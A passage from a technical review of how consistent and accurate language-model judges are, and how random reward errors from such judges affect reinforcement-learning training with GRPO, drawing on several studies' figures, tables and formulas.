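Most of the instability comes from borderline items. Yorke measured how strongly GPT-4.1 preferred one answer in one run, then checked how often the outcome changed between other runs. It changed for 43.4% of prompts with no initial preference and 33.8% of those with the weakest preference, compared with 4.3% and 5.5% at the two strongest levels. Yagubyan's results are similarly uneven. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of minority verdicts averaged 13.3%, but the median was only 4%, and eight of the 29 questions produced the same verdict in all 50 calls.

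Harder tasks tend to have more borderline items. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested how well 16 judges agreed with themselves at temperature 0. Average reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set that includes mathematics and coding problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.988 to 0.915, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at about 0.98.

How task type affects consistency depends on the judge. In Yagubyan's experiment, both judges were stable on knowledge questions, where fewer than 5% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict. On coding questions, the share was 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for GPT-4.1-mini, but on reasoning questions it was 11% for GPT-4o-mini and 32% for GPT-4.1-mini. The experiment had only two to four questions of each type, so these differences could be due to chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that consistency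 also varied between criteria applied to the same texts. When scoring summaries from 1 to 5, the DeepSeek and Qwen models were fairly consistent on coherence and factual accuracy but very inconsistent on fluency.

A finer scale has more boundaries between labels, so a judge's repeated verdicts are more likely to differ. In Agent World Model, each of the three judges gave unanimous verdicts on a smaller share of trajectories when using four labels instead of two. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share fell the most, from 82.0% to 65.0%. When Yagubyan's judges scored single answers from 1 to 10, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points on average, so scoring each answer once could easily rank the wrong one higher.

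How researchers convert labels into outcomes matters less. Yorke's study counts a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other as a win or a loss. Counting these cases as ties instead lowers the share of changed outcomes only from 21.2% to 19.3%.

In Yorke's results, the largest difference came from whether the judge reasoned before its verdict. With instructions that put accuracy first, 19.3% of outcomes changed between runs when GPT-4.1 reasoned first, and only 2.0% changed when it returned a label alone. This fits the explanation that small numerical differences accumulate over a long text. But removing the reasoning also changes the verdicts. Under Arena-Hard's original criteria, the label-only version, which also dropped several other instructions, differed from the default on 41.6% of outcomes and raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. Yorke didn't compare either version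 with human labels, so these results don't show that the more consistent version is more accurate.

### What fixing the temperature achieves

Lowering the temperature makes a judge's scores vary less between runs. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times each at three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 1.01 at a temperature of 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0. The average scores ranked the responses in much the same order at every temperature, and their rank correlation with the responses' intended levels was about 0.88. However, the responses came from only three widely separated levels, which made them easy to rank.

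The reduction also varies between models. When Yagubyan lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the share of minority verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The verdicts on one question still split evenly at temperature 0. A judge that always chose the first answer would produce such a split if the order of the answers kept changing, so the remaining disagreement may not all come from numerical variation.

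A judge's sampling temperature has little effect on its accuracy. Li, Sleem and colleagues varied the temperature between 0.01 and 1.0, and agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench changed by at most 0.02 in each of the 12 settings they tested. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching sampling off makes judges less accurate, but the losses on SummaC were 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the usual variation between single runs.

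A low temperature also keeps repeated calls from showing how close a decision was. In the "0.5 mm" example, the probability of "accept" is only 52.5% at temperature 1, yet at temperature 0 the judge would accept this wrong answer every time, apart from numerical differences. A small change to the prompt can still overturn such a verdict. Yagubyan reworded the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

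Developers who run a judge on their own hardware can also remove the numerical differences. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 descriptions of Feynman then came out identical. The change slowed generation. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, widely used software for running language models, adopted this approach. Replies may still change if the hardware or software version changes, so a long training run needs to keep both fixed.

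### How many calls does a stable majority need?

Taking the majority of several verdicts reduces rerun noise for any judge, including one whose temperature the developer can't control. Yagubyan estimated how many calls this takes by drawing smaller samples from the 50 verdicts on each question and checking how often a sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. The table shows the smallest number of calls that reached each level of agreement. "Stable" questions are those with less than 10% of verdicts in the minority.

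| Questions | 90% match | 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 calls | 11 calls |
| 14 stable questions | 1 call | 3 calls |
| 15 unstable questions | 15 calls | more than 50 calls |

A single call matched the full majority 86.6% of the time. As the binomial distribution predicts, the number of calls needed to find the majority verdict reliably rises steeply near an even split. If a judge accepts an answer with probability 0.9, three calls give an accepting majority 97% of the time. At 0.7, it takes about 15 calls to reach 95%, and at 0.55 about 270. Making the same number of calls for every rollout therefore uses most of them on answers that one call would have settled, and still leaves the closest cases undecided. Making a few calls for every rollout and adding more only where the verdicts disagree takes fewer calls overall. With more calls, the majority converges on the verdict the judge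 gives most often, which may be wrong.

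## Can a judge be consistent but wrong, and do repeated calls help?

A judge can give the same wrong verdict every time. Repeated calls remove only the part of the error that varies between calls, which is often the smaller part. Combining different judges can remove more, but only if they make different mistakes, and current models often make the same ones.

### Error that repeats and error that averages out

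Suppose a judge accepts a particular answer with probability $q$ on each call, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The expected squared error of one verdict is

$$(q-y)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is the gap between the judge's average verdict and the right one, which persists across calls. The second term is noise that varies from call to call. Averaging $n$ independent calls divides the second term by $n$ and leaves the first unchanged. The table applies this to four judges grading the incorrect answer "0.5 mm".

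| Judge | Chance that one call accepts | Error that repeats | Error that averages out | Chance that a majority of five accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right, consistent | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.001% |
| Usually right, inconsistent | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 16% |
| Usually wrong, inconsistent | 70% | 0.49 | 0.21 | 84% |
| Usually wrong, consistent | 99% | 0.98 | 0.0099 | 99.999% |

Two calls differ 42% of the time for both the second and third judges, so consistency statistics can't distinguish them. High accuracy does guarantee some consistency. If a judge is wrong on 5% of calls, two calls differ at most 9.5% of the time on average.

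The last column is the probability that at least three of five calls accept:

$$10q^3(1-q)^2 + 5q^4(1-q) + q^5$$

Voting pushes each verdict further in the direction the judge already leans. Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of accepting each answer in one group, which makes up 80% of wrong answers, and a 70% chance of accepting each of the rest. Its false-positive rate is 18% with one call and 16.8% with a majority vote of five calls. The vote almost eliminates false positives in the first group but makes them more frequent in the second.

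For training, the average of five verdicts can be a better reward than a majority vote. Suppose a judge accepts a correct answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 70% of the time. The expected rewards for the two answers then differ by 0.20. Averaging five calls keeps this gap and cuts the variance caused by rerunning the judge to a fifth. A majority vote shrinks the gap to 0.15, because it accepts both answers most of the time. Requiring all five calls to accept would widen the gap to 0.42, but it would also reject the correct answer 41% of the time.

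### Stable scores that disagree with people

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preregistered audit, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each model scored every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Nine models reached the study's threshold for reproducible scores with one call, and the other three needed two.

The judges still disagreed with one another. On average, the most lenient scored essays 30 points above the human reference and the strictest 189 points below it. Sunkavalli divided the variance in the scores by source:

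| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between essay topics | 60.2% |
| Some judges being stricter overall | 16.7% |
| Judges differing on particular topics | 1.0% |
| Judges differing on particular essays | 14.3% |
| Reruns of the same judge on the same essay | 7.8% |

Overall strictness matters little to GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward, so a judge that deducts 189 points from every answer produces the same update as one that deducts none. Disagreement between judges about particular essays doesn't cancel this way. When one judge scores several essays on the same topic, this disagreement accounts for about 65% of the variance not due to real differences between the essays, and rerun noise accounts for the other 35%. Even unlimited calls would remove only the rerun noise. These figures also leave out any mistakes that all 12 judges share,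 since those don't show up as disagreement.

Comparing the judges with people can reveal mistakes the judges share, but the human scores for these essays came from practice websites and their reliability is unknown. The correlation between the human scores and the judges' scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. Using 100 human-scored essays to correct for each judge's average strictness reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, so most of the error remained. Sunkavalli also tested the judges on four sets of English essays that two trained raters had scored. The best judge's error was smaller than the typical difference between the two raters on only one of the four sets.

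A judge can also repeat the error of favoring one position. Norman and colleagues also measured this position bias for 21 judges. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had a rerun reliability of 0.992, among the highest in the study. It also had the largest position bias, with one position's share of wins 19 points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. Its agreement with the correctness labels on JudgeBench was low (kappa 0.29). Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as consistent on MT-Bench and had a bias of 12.5 points.

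Repeating the same prompt can't reveal a judge's bias toward the first answer, but swapping the two answers can. A judge that always picks the first answer will pick a different one after the swap, and averaging the two verdicts gives a tie. More generally, extra calls can cancel an error only if something that causes the error changes between calls.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a small comparison of two judges in which the more consistent one was less accurate. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each scored 300 answers from a very small model three times, on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people also scored every answer and agreed closely with one another.

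| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from human scores | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score relative to people | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

The difference in correlation could easily be due to chance, but the difference in average distance is clear. Much of LLaMA's error came from scoring answers too generously overall, which GRPO would partly cancel. The weak correlation is more worrying for training because it suggests both judges often rank answers differently from people.

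### When more calls to one judge help

In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, Frohn (2026) tested majority voting on 900 conversations in which students explained their answers to high-school mathematics questions. Four models decided whether each student had met each criterion, for a total of 2,100 decisions. Frohn compared the majority vote from one, three, five and seven calls with the majority vote of three trained people. For GPT-5.4, kappa with the human labels was 0.701 with one call and 0.714 with seven. No model gained more than 0.02, and the overall effect of extra calls was not statistically significant.

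Repeated calls gave judgments too similar for voting to change much. Fleiss' kappa between calls was 0.942 for GPT-5.4 and ranged from 0.886 to 0.969 across the models. If students had met half of the criteria, two GPT-5.4 calls would differ on about 3% of decisions, while a single call would disagree with people on about 15%. Most disagreements with people would therefore recur on every call. Frohn cites a similar result from Xue and colleagues, who found that five votes from one model improved agreement with human scores by less than 1%. Combining five different models helped more, although agreement remained modest.

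Extra calls helped somewhat more in a harder task. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide which of two attempts at a programming task had succeeded. With a scoring method described below, averaging 16 evaluations raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. The gains diminished with more calls, which Kwok and colleagues attribute to biases that recur on the harder examples.

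### How many votes is a panel of judges worth?

A panel of different models can correct errors that one model repeats, as long as the others don't make them too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measures how often errors coincide by computing the correlation between each pair of judges' mistakes. It is 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their mistakes coincide only as often as chance predicts. For $k$ judges with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the effective number of independent votes is

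$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Kohli's panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 items, each with 100 human labels. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

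The same formula shows why repeated calls to one judge add so little. If errors on any two calls had a correlation of 0.9, five calls would be worth 1.09 independent votes.

Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with about 94% for simulated judges with the same error rates but independent mistakes. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

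The best single judge matched the panel on this dataset and beat it on three others, though Kohli needed the human labels to identify that judge. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* points out that Dawid–Skene and majority voting both assume the judges' errors are independent once the true label is known, and can be confidently wrong when they are not.

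Newer judges are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers in which one answer was known to be better.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
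| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All 11 models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was only about one point more accurate than its average member. If three judges with 92% accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. But errors were about as correlated across providers as among the Gemini models, so using different providers didn't make them independent.

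Adding weaker models to a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok increased the number of effective votes, which measures how little the judges' mistakes overlap, regardless of how many each judge makes. But it made the majority vote less accurate. On 300 safety comparisons, however, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the 11-model panel did best, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the panel of three.

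Calling a panel of models can still work better than rerunning one model. Apollo Research (2026) found that averaging scores from several providers' judges consistently beat calling one judge repeatedly, and that two cheap models often beat one call to an expensive model. These studies tested panels as evaluators and did not train a policy on their verdicts.

### Training on two judges

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested two-judge rewards in GRPO. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions, with judges that read a rubric and gave each answer one overall rating. They scored the models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics. The untrained model scored 0.257, and training with a single judge raised this to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on which of five judges was used.

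Averaging two judges was no better than using the stronger one, so Liu and colleagues made two changes. The first discards an answer if the judges' ratings differ by more than their chosen cut-off of 1.2 points on a five-point scale. They replace the answer's reward with the average reward of the remaining answers in its group, which makes its advantage zero.

The second change uses the probabilities that each judge assigns to the ratings from 1 to 5 to calculate an expected rating and a variance. The judge's weight is 1/(1 + variance). Suppose one judge is certain of a 4, and the other gives 50% each to 1 and 5. The first judge has a variance of 0 and a weight of 1. The second has an expected rating of 3 and a variance of 4, so its weight is 0.2. The combined rating is (4 + 0.2 × 3)/1.2 = 3.83, which is closer to the confident judge's 4 than the simple average of 3.5 is.

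| Reward | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the two judges alone | 0.338 | 0.339 |
| Simple average | 0.307 | not reported |
| Simple average, disagreements discarded | 0.347 | 0.295 |
| Weighted by probability | not available | 0.330 |
| Weighted by probability, disagreements discarded | not available | 0.364 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that discarding disagreements matters most, but their results are mixed. Discarding them helped with the first pair of judges, but with the second pair it produced a worse model than either judge alone did, until it was combined with the weighting. The results were also sensitive to the cut-off: in a test on 1,000 prompts, the score was 0.314 with no answers discarded, 0.273 with 2% discarded and 0.330 with 5% discarded. Such large swings suggest that part of the difference is random variation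 between training runs, which the reported HealthBench intervals don't cover.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with answer keys, Liu and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds. The best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Discarding cases where two judges disagree catches errors only when the judges make different mistakes. If both accept the same wrong answer, the filter keeps it. The filter can also remove useful evidence, for example when only one judge notices a dangerous recommendation in a medical answer.

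### Averaging many small verdicts

A checklist is a rubric whose items all have equal weight, so the reward is the share of requirements met. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, call training on such rewards Soft-RLVR. If the item errors are independent, the variance of the reward falls in proportion to the number of items $K$. With equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$ between item errors, it is

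$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\bigl(1+(K-1)\rho\bigr)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one item's verdict. With eight items, this is 12.5% of $\sigma^2$ if the errors are independent, but 39% if their correlation is 0.3. Errors can be correlated because the same judge reads the same answer each time, so one misunderstanding can affect several items. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that independence is an idealisation. A checklist also can't correct a judge that is too lenient on every item.

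The partial credit also rewards incomplete answers. If an instruction has three requirements and the best answer in a group meets two, that answer gets a positive advantage even though it fails the task.

Dash and colleagues tested checklists in GRPO by training a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, with one judge call per checklist item. They measured the results on IFEval, where code checks each requirement. The model scored 73.9% before training.

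| Judge | Checklist reward | One overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% | 85.6% |

The checklist helped with the weaker judge but not with the stronger one. This fits the idea that averaging matters most when individual verdicts are noisy. But the checklist also allowed partial credit, while the overall verdict was only 0 or 1, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

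In a separate experiment, Dash and colleagues used the policy as its own judge and called it several times for each item. Increasing the number of calls from three to eight raised the final score from 76.3% to 77.0%, or about four of the benchmark's 541 prompts. This is weak evidence that repeated calls improve training.

### Using the probability of a verdict

A developer can use the judge's probability of accepting an answer as the reward, as in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, or its probability-weighted average score, as in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Both methods remove the noise from sampling a final verdict without relying on independent calls. If the judge reasons first, the developer still needs more calls to average over different lines of reasoning. Neither method corrects an error the judge repeats. For example, if the judge gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and a correct one 0.6,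 the wrong answer will always get a higher reward.

The main advantage of weighted scores is that they distinguish more finely between answers. In the programming comparisons by Kwok and colleagues, ordinary scores tied on 26.7% of pairs, while weighted scores never tied. One weighted evaluation was about as accurate as the average of 16 ordinary ones.

Breaking ties also creates some wrong rankings. Kwok and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt 100 times. With ordinary scores on a scale from 1 to 5, the successful attempt scored higher 12 times and the two tied 88 times. With weighted scores on the same scale, the successful attempt scored higher 69 times and the failed one 31 times. If each tie counts as half correct, accuracy rose from 56% to 69%. A scale with 20 levels raised it to 77%.

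Kwok and colleagues also used weighted scores as a supplementary reward when training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO. An answer-key check supplied the main reward, and the judge's weighted comparisons of the reasoning added a smaller one, which could distinguish between answers even when all of them were wrong. Averaged over three seeds, the policy reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer training steps than it did without the judge. This comparison shows a benefit from adding the judge's scores but doesn't isolate the benefit of weighting them by probability.

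## What do random reward errors do to training?

Random errors weaken the signal that separates correct answers from wrong ones. On average, training still moves in the right direction as long as the checker accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. In experiments that deliberately flipped rewards, most losses ranged from nothing measurable to about 30 points of accuracy, and a few runs learned nothing or collapsed. The loss depended on the model, the training settings and whether the errors affected single answers or whole groups.

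Here, a reward error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Unlike exploitable errors, random errors don't let the policy earn more reward by changing how it writes.

### From error rates to a weaker signal

Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ be the checker's false-positive and false-negative rates. A wrong answer earns an average reward of $\rho^+$, and a correct one earns $1-\rho^-$. A single formula covers both cases:

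$$E[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^* = \rho^+ + J\,r^*$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward the checker gives. The constant $\rho^+$ is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. What remains is the true difference from the average, multiplied by J.

Gupta and Joshi report error rates that Cai and colleagues (2025) measured for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table applies these rates to a group of eight answers, three of which are correct.

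| | Perfect checker | Rule | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0% | 0% | 33.6% |
| False-negative rate | 0% | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| J | 1 | 0.896 | 0.502 |
| Average reward, correct answer | 1 | 0.896 | 0.838 |
| Average reward, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0.336 |
| Average reward, whole group | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.524 |
| Correct answer minus group average | +0.625 | +0.560 | +0.314 |
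| Wrong answer minus group average | −0.375 | −0.336 | −0.188 |

The last two rows are the average advantages in Dr. GRPO, and the judge's are about half those of the perfect checker. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that random errors then multiply the average update by

$$\alpha = J\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

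where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $\tilde\sigma$ that of the noisy ones. This factor is also the correlation between the checker's verdicts and actual correctness. For the group in the table it is 0.92 for the rule and 0.49 for the judge.

Random flips shrink the average difference between the rewards for correct and incorrect answers, but each reward is still 0 or 1, so the standard deviation hardly changes. With 10% flips and three correct answers in eight, it moves from 0.484 to 0.490, and $\alpha$ is 0.79, almost the same as J (0.80). Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, therefore leaves almost all of the shrinkage in place. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, argues that GRPO cancels the shrinkage exactly, because this division removes any constant factor from the rewards and Adam, the usual optimiser, removes any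 constant factor from the update. That would be right if the checker multiplied every reward by J. Adam can enlarge a small update, but it enlarges the random part together with the signal.

### How many more rollouts does a noisy checker need?

Each update varies randomly because it is based on a limited sample of answers. With $n$ rollouts, this variation is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the signal is proportional to J. If the variance of the rewards stays about the same, the ratio of signal to variation is proportional to $J\sqrt{n}$, so $n$ must grow as $1/J^2$ to keep the ratio constant. Cai and colleagues' rule would need about 1.25 times as many rollouts as a perfect checker, and their judge about four times as many.

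In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find a smaller increase in training steps, by a factor of $1/J$, or about twice as many when $J$ is 0.5. They follow only the policy's average movement, as if each step used unlimited rollouts. The two results are compatible because doubling the number of steps restores the total movement but also adds random variation. Doubling the rollouts per step as well removes the excess variation, so training uses four times as many rollouts in total.

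### What happens when J reaches zero?

Rad and colleagues describe training on one question by the share $w$ of the policy's answers that are wrong. In the simplest version of their model, this share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is below zero, they take over, and at exactly zero the policy drifts without any systematic change. Rad and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, in which a small change in one quantity switches a system from one state to another. They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO to write Python programs under different levels of artificial noise. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

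In this model, when J is positive, noise changes how fast the policy learns, but the policy still reaches perfect accuracy. This result depends on the strong assumptions that training continues indefinitely, with small updates and no penalty for drifting from the reference copy of the model, and that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted by the checker. The policy must also solve the question occasionally at the start, since otherwise there is no correct answer to reinforce. If the error rates change during training, the current sign of J determines whether accuracy rises or falls.

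A rule with a high average J can have a negative J on a question with a faulty key. For example, J was −0.20 on the length question with the key "5 m". Further training then makes the policy worse at that kind of question while its average accuracy improves.

### Are false positives or false negatives more costly?

At equal J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate), how much errors shrink GRPO's updates depends on the type of error and how often the policy is right. Suppose 10% of the policy's answers are correct and J is 0.3. If all the errors are false negatives, the checker rejects 70% of the correct answers and all the wrong ones, so it accepts 3% of answers, all of them correct. If all the errors are false positives, it accepts 73% of answers, and 63 of every 73 it accepts are wrong. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.17 with false negatives and 0.44 with false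 positives. Because GRPO divides by this standard deviation, the average update is 53% of the size it would be without errors in the first case, but only 20% in the second.

Rad and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3 the policy reached 16.0% when false negatives dominated and 14.6% when false positives did, compared with 20.8% without noise. Correct programs were rare throughout, which is when false positives should do more harm.

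The order reverses when most answers are correct. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the two percentages in the example swap. The next table shows how many rollouts training needs with each of the two MATH-500 checkers, relative to a perfect checker ($1/\alpha^2$), assuming their error rates are the same on easy and hard questions.

| Share of answers that are correct | Rule | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
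| 5% | 1.1 | 19 |
| 37.5% | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 95% | 3.3 | 13 |

On hard questions, the judge's false positives far outnumber the few correct answers, while the deterministic verifier's false negatives have almost no effect. Those false negatives begin to matter when the questions are easy.

This may explain a result that seems to contradict Rad and colleagues. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives in GRPO runs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The formula predicts this result if the models already solved many of the problems more than half the time.

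In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested 25 combinations of two error rates, but they point out that their design can't show which kind of error is worse. In each group, they rejected all correct responses with probability $a$ and, independently, accepted all wrong ones with probability $b$. If only one of these happens, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal. If both happen, every advantage changes sign. With $a$ at 10% and $b$ at 50%, 45% of groups keep their advantages, 5% reverse them and 50% lose them, and swapping the two rates gives the same percentages.

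### Experiments that flip rewards on purpose

In their main experiments, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP programming exercises, with 16 rollouts per exercise and three unit tests each. At a chosen rate, they inverted the test results for a whole group of rollouts, so that good programs scored badly and bad ones well. They then evaluated the model with the true tests on 90 held-out exercises, averaging over two late checkpoints and three to six runs per setting. The score stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0% at rates up to 20% and was 2.0 points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the change at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

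Performance dropped sharply at higher noise levels. The best score of a run was 8 points lower on average at 40% noise and 30 points lower at 50%. Although J was zero at 50% noise, the policy still improved from 49% before training to 60%, because a penalty for omitting the code block stayed free of noise and the policy could still learn the required format.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with the rewards flipped for some questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.85% without noise. With 50% flipped, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts when J is zero. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

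Hou trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on GSM8K and randomly flipped some of the rewards, each independently. With 10% of rewards flipped, two runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement from clean training. With 30% flipped, the figures were 61% and 83%, but these were measured earlier in training and on a different set of questions. Hou also used the same checkers to pick the best of 32 answers from the model before this training. With 10% of verdicts flipped, this selection lost 43% of the possible gain. A single wrong verdict can decide which answer is picked, whereas training averages over thousands of verdicts.

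El Mansouri and colleagues found the largest losses. They also flipped each answer's reward independently, mostly with Dr. GRPO and unequal error rates. The table compares the experiments, using each run's best score for Plesner and colleagues because those scores are available for both kinds of noise.

| Study | Model and test | What flips | J | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | whole groups | 0.8 | 0.6 |
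| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | single answers | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Hou | OLMo-2-1B, GSM8K | single answers | 0.8 | 2.3 in one run, gain of 1.5 in the other |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | single answers | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | whole groups | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Hou | OLMo-2-1B, GSM8K | single answers | 0.4 | 1.6 and 3.6 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | single answers | 0.3 | 12.1 |
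| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | single answers | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | single answers | 0.3 | 27.4 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | whole questions | 0.2 | 3.8 |

J doesn't determine the loss by itself. At a J of 0.3, one model lost 0.2 points and another trained on the same benchmark lost 27.4.

### Why the losses differ so much

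Part of the difference comes from the structure of the noise. Plesner and colleagues compared structures at a 10% noise rate, although mostly with one or two runs per setting. Noise applied separately to each answer or test result lowered the best score by 3.0 to 4.6 points across two models, while noise shared by the whole group lowered it by at most 1.4 points.

Inverting every reward in a group reverses the ranking of its answers and multiplies each advantage by −1. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$, which has the correct sign for any $p$ below one half. Flipping the rewards of single answers can instead corrupt part of the ranking and give equally good answers different rewards. The average reward is the same under both kinds of noise, but the average advantages can differ because GRPO normalises each group separately.

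Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time an exercise came up. With 48 exercises per step and 260 steps, each exercise appeared about 33 times. At a noise rate of 30%, fewer than 1% of exercises would have had inverted rewards on most visits. At 40%, where the large losses began, the share would have been about 12%. A matching rule that can't parse "1/2 metre" makes the same mistake on all 33 visits, so these results are weak evidence of how much persistent error a policy can tolerate. Zhu and Kang's false answer keys, which were the model's own wrong answers, were persistent errors. Gupta and Joshi report that these keys lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

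Slower learning does little harm if the training budget leaves time to catch up. Rad and colleagues estimate that Hou's 80 steps at a J of 0.8 are equivalent to about 64 clean steps, and Hou chose 80 because accuracy in one of the clean runs was already levelling off by then. But more computation doesn't always close the gap. In the GSM8K experiments with the two small Qwen2.5 models, noise still hurt performance as the number of rollouts per question grew, and each increase helped less than the one before.

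The penalty for drifting from the reference model, known as the KL penalty, can turn a delay into a permanent loss. It pulls the policy back with constant strength while noise weakens the forward push, so the two balance at a lower accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues show that the success rate $c$ settles where

$$c = \frac{1}{1+\frac{1-c_0}{c_0}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{J}{\beta\,\tilde\sigma(c)}\right)}$$

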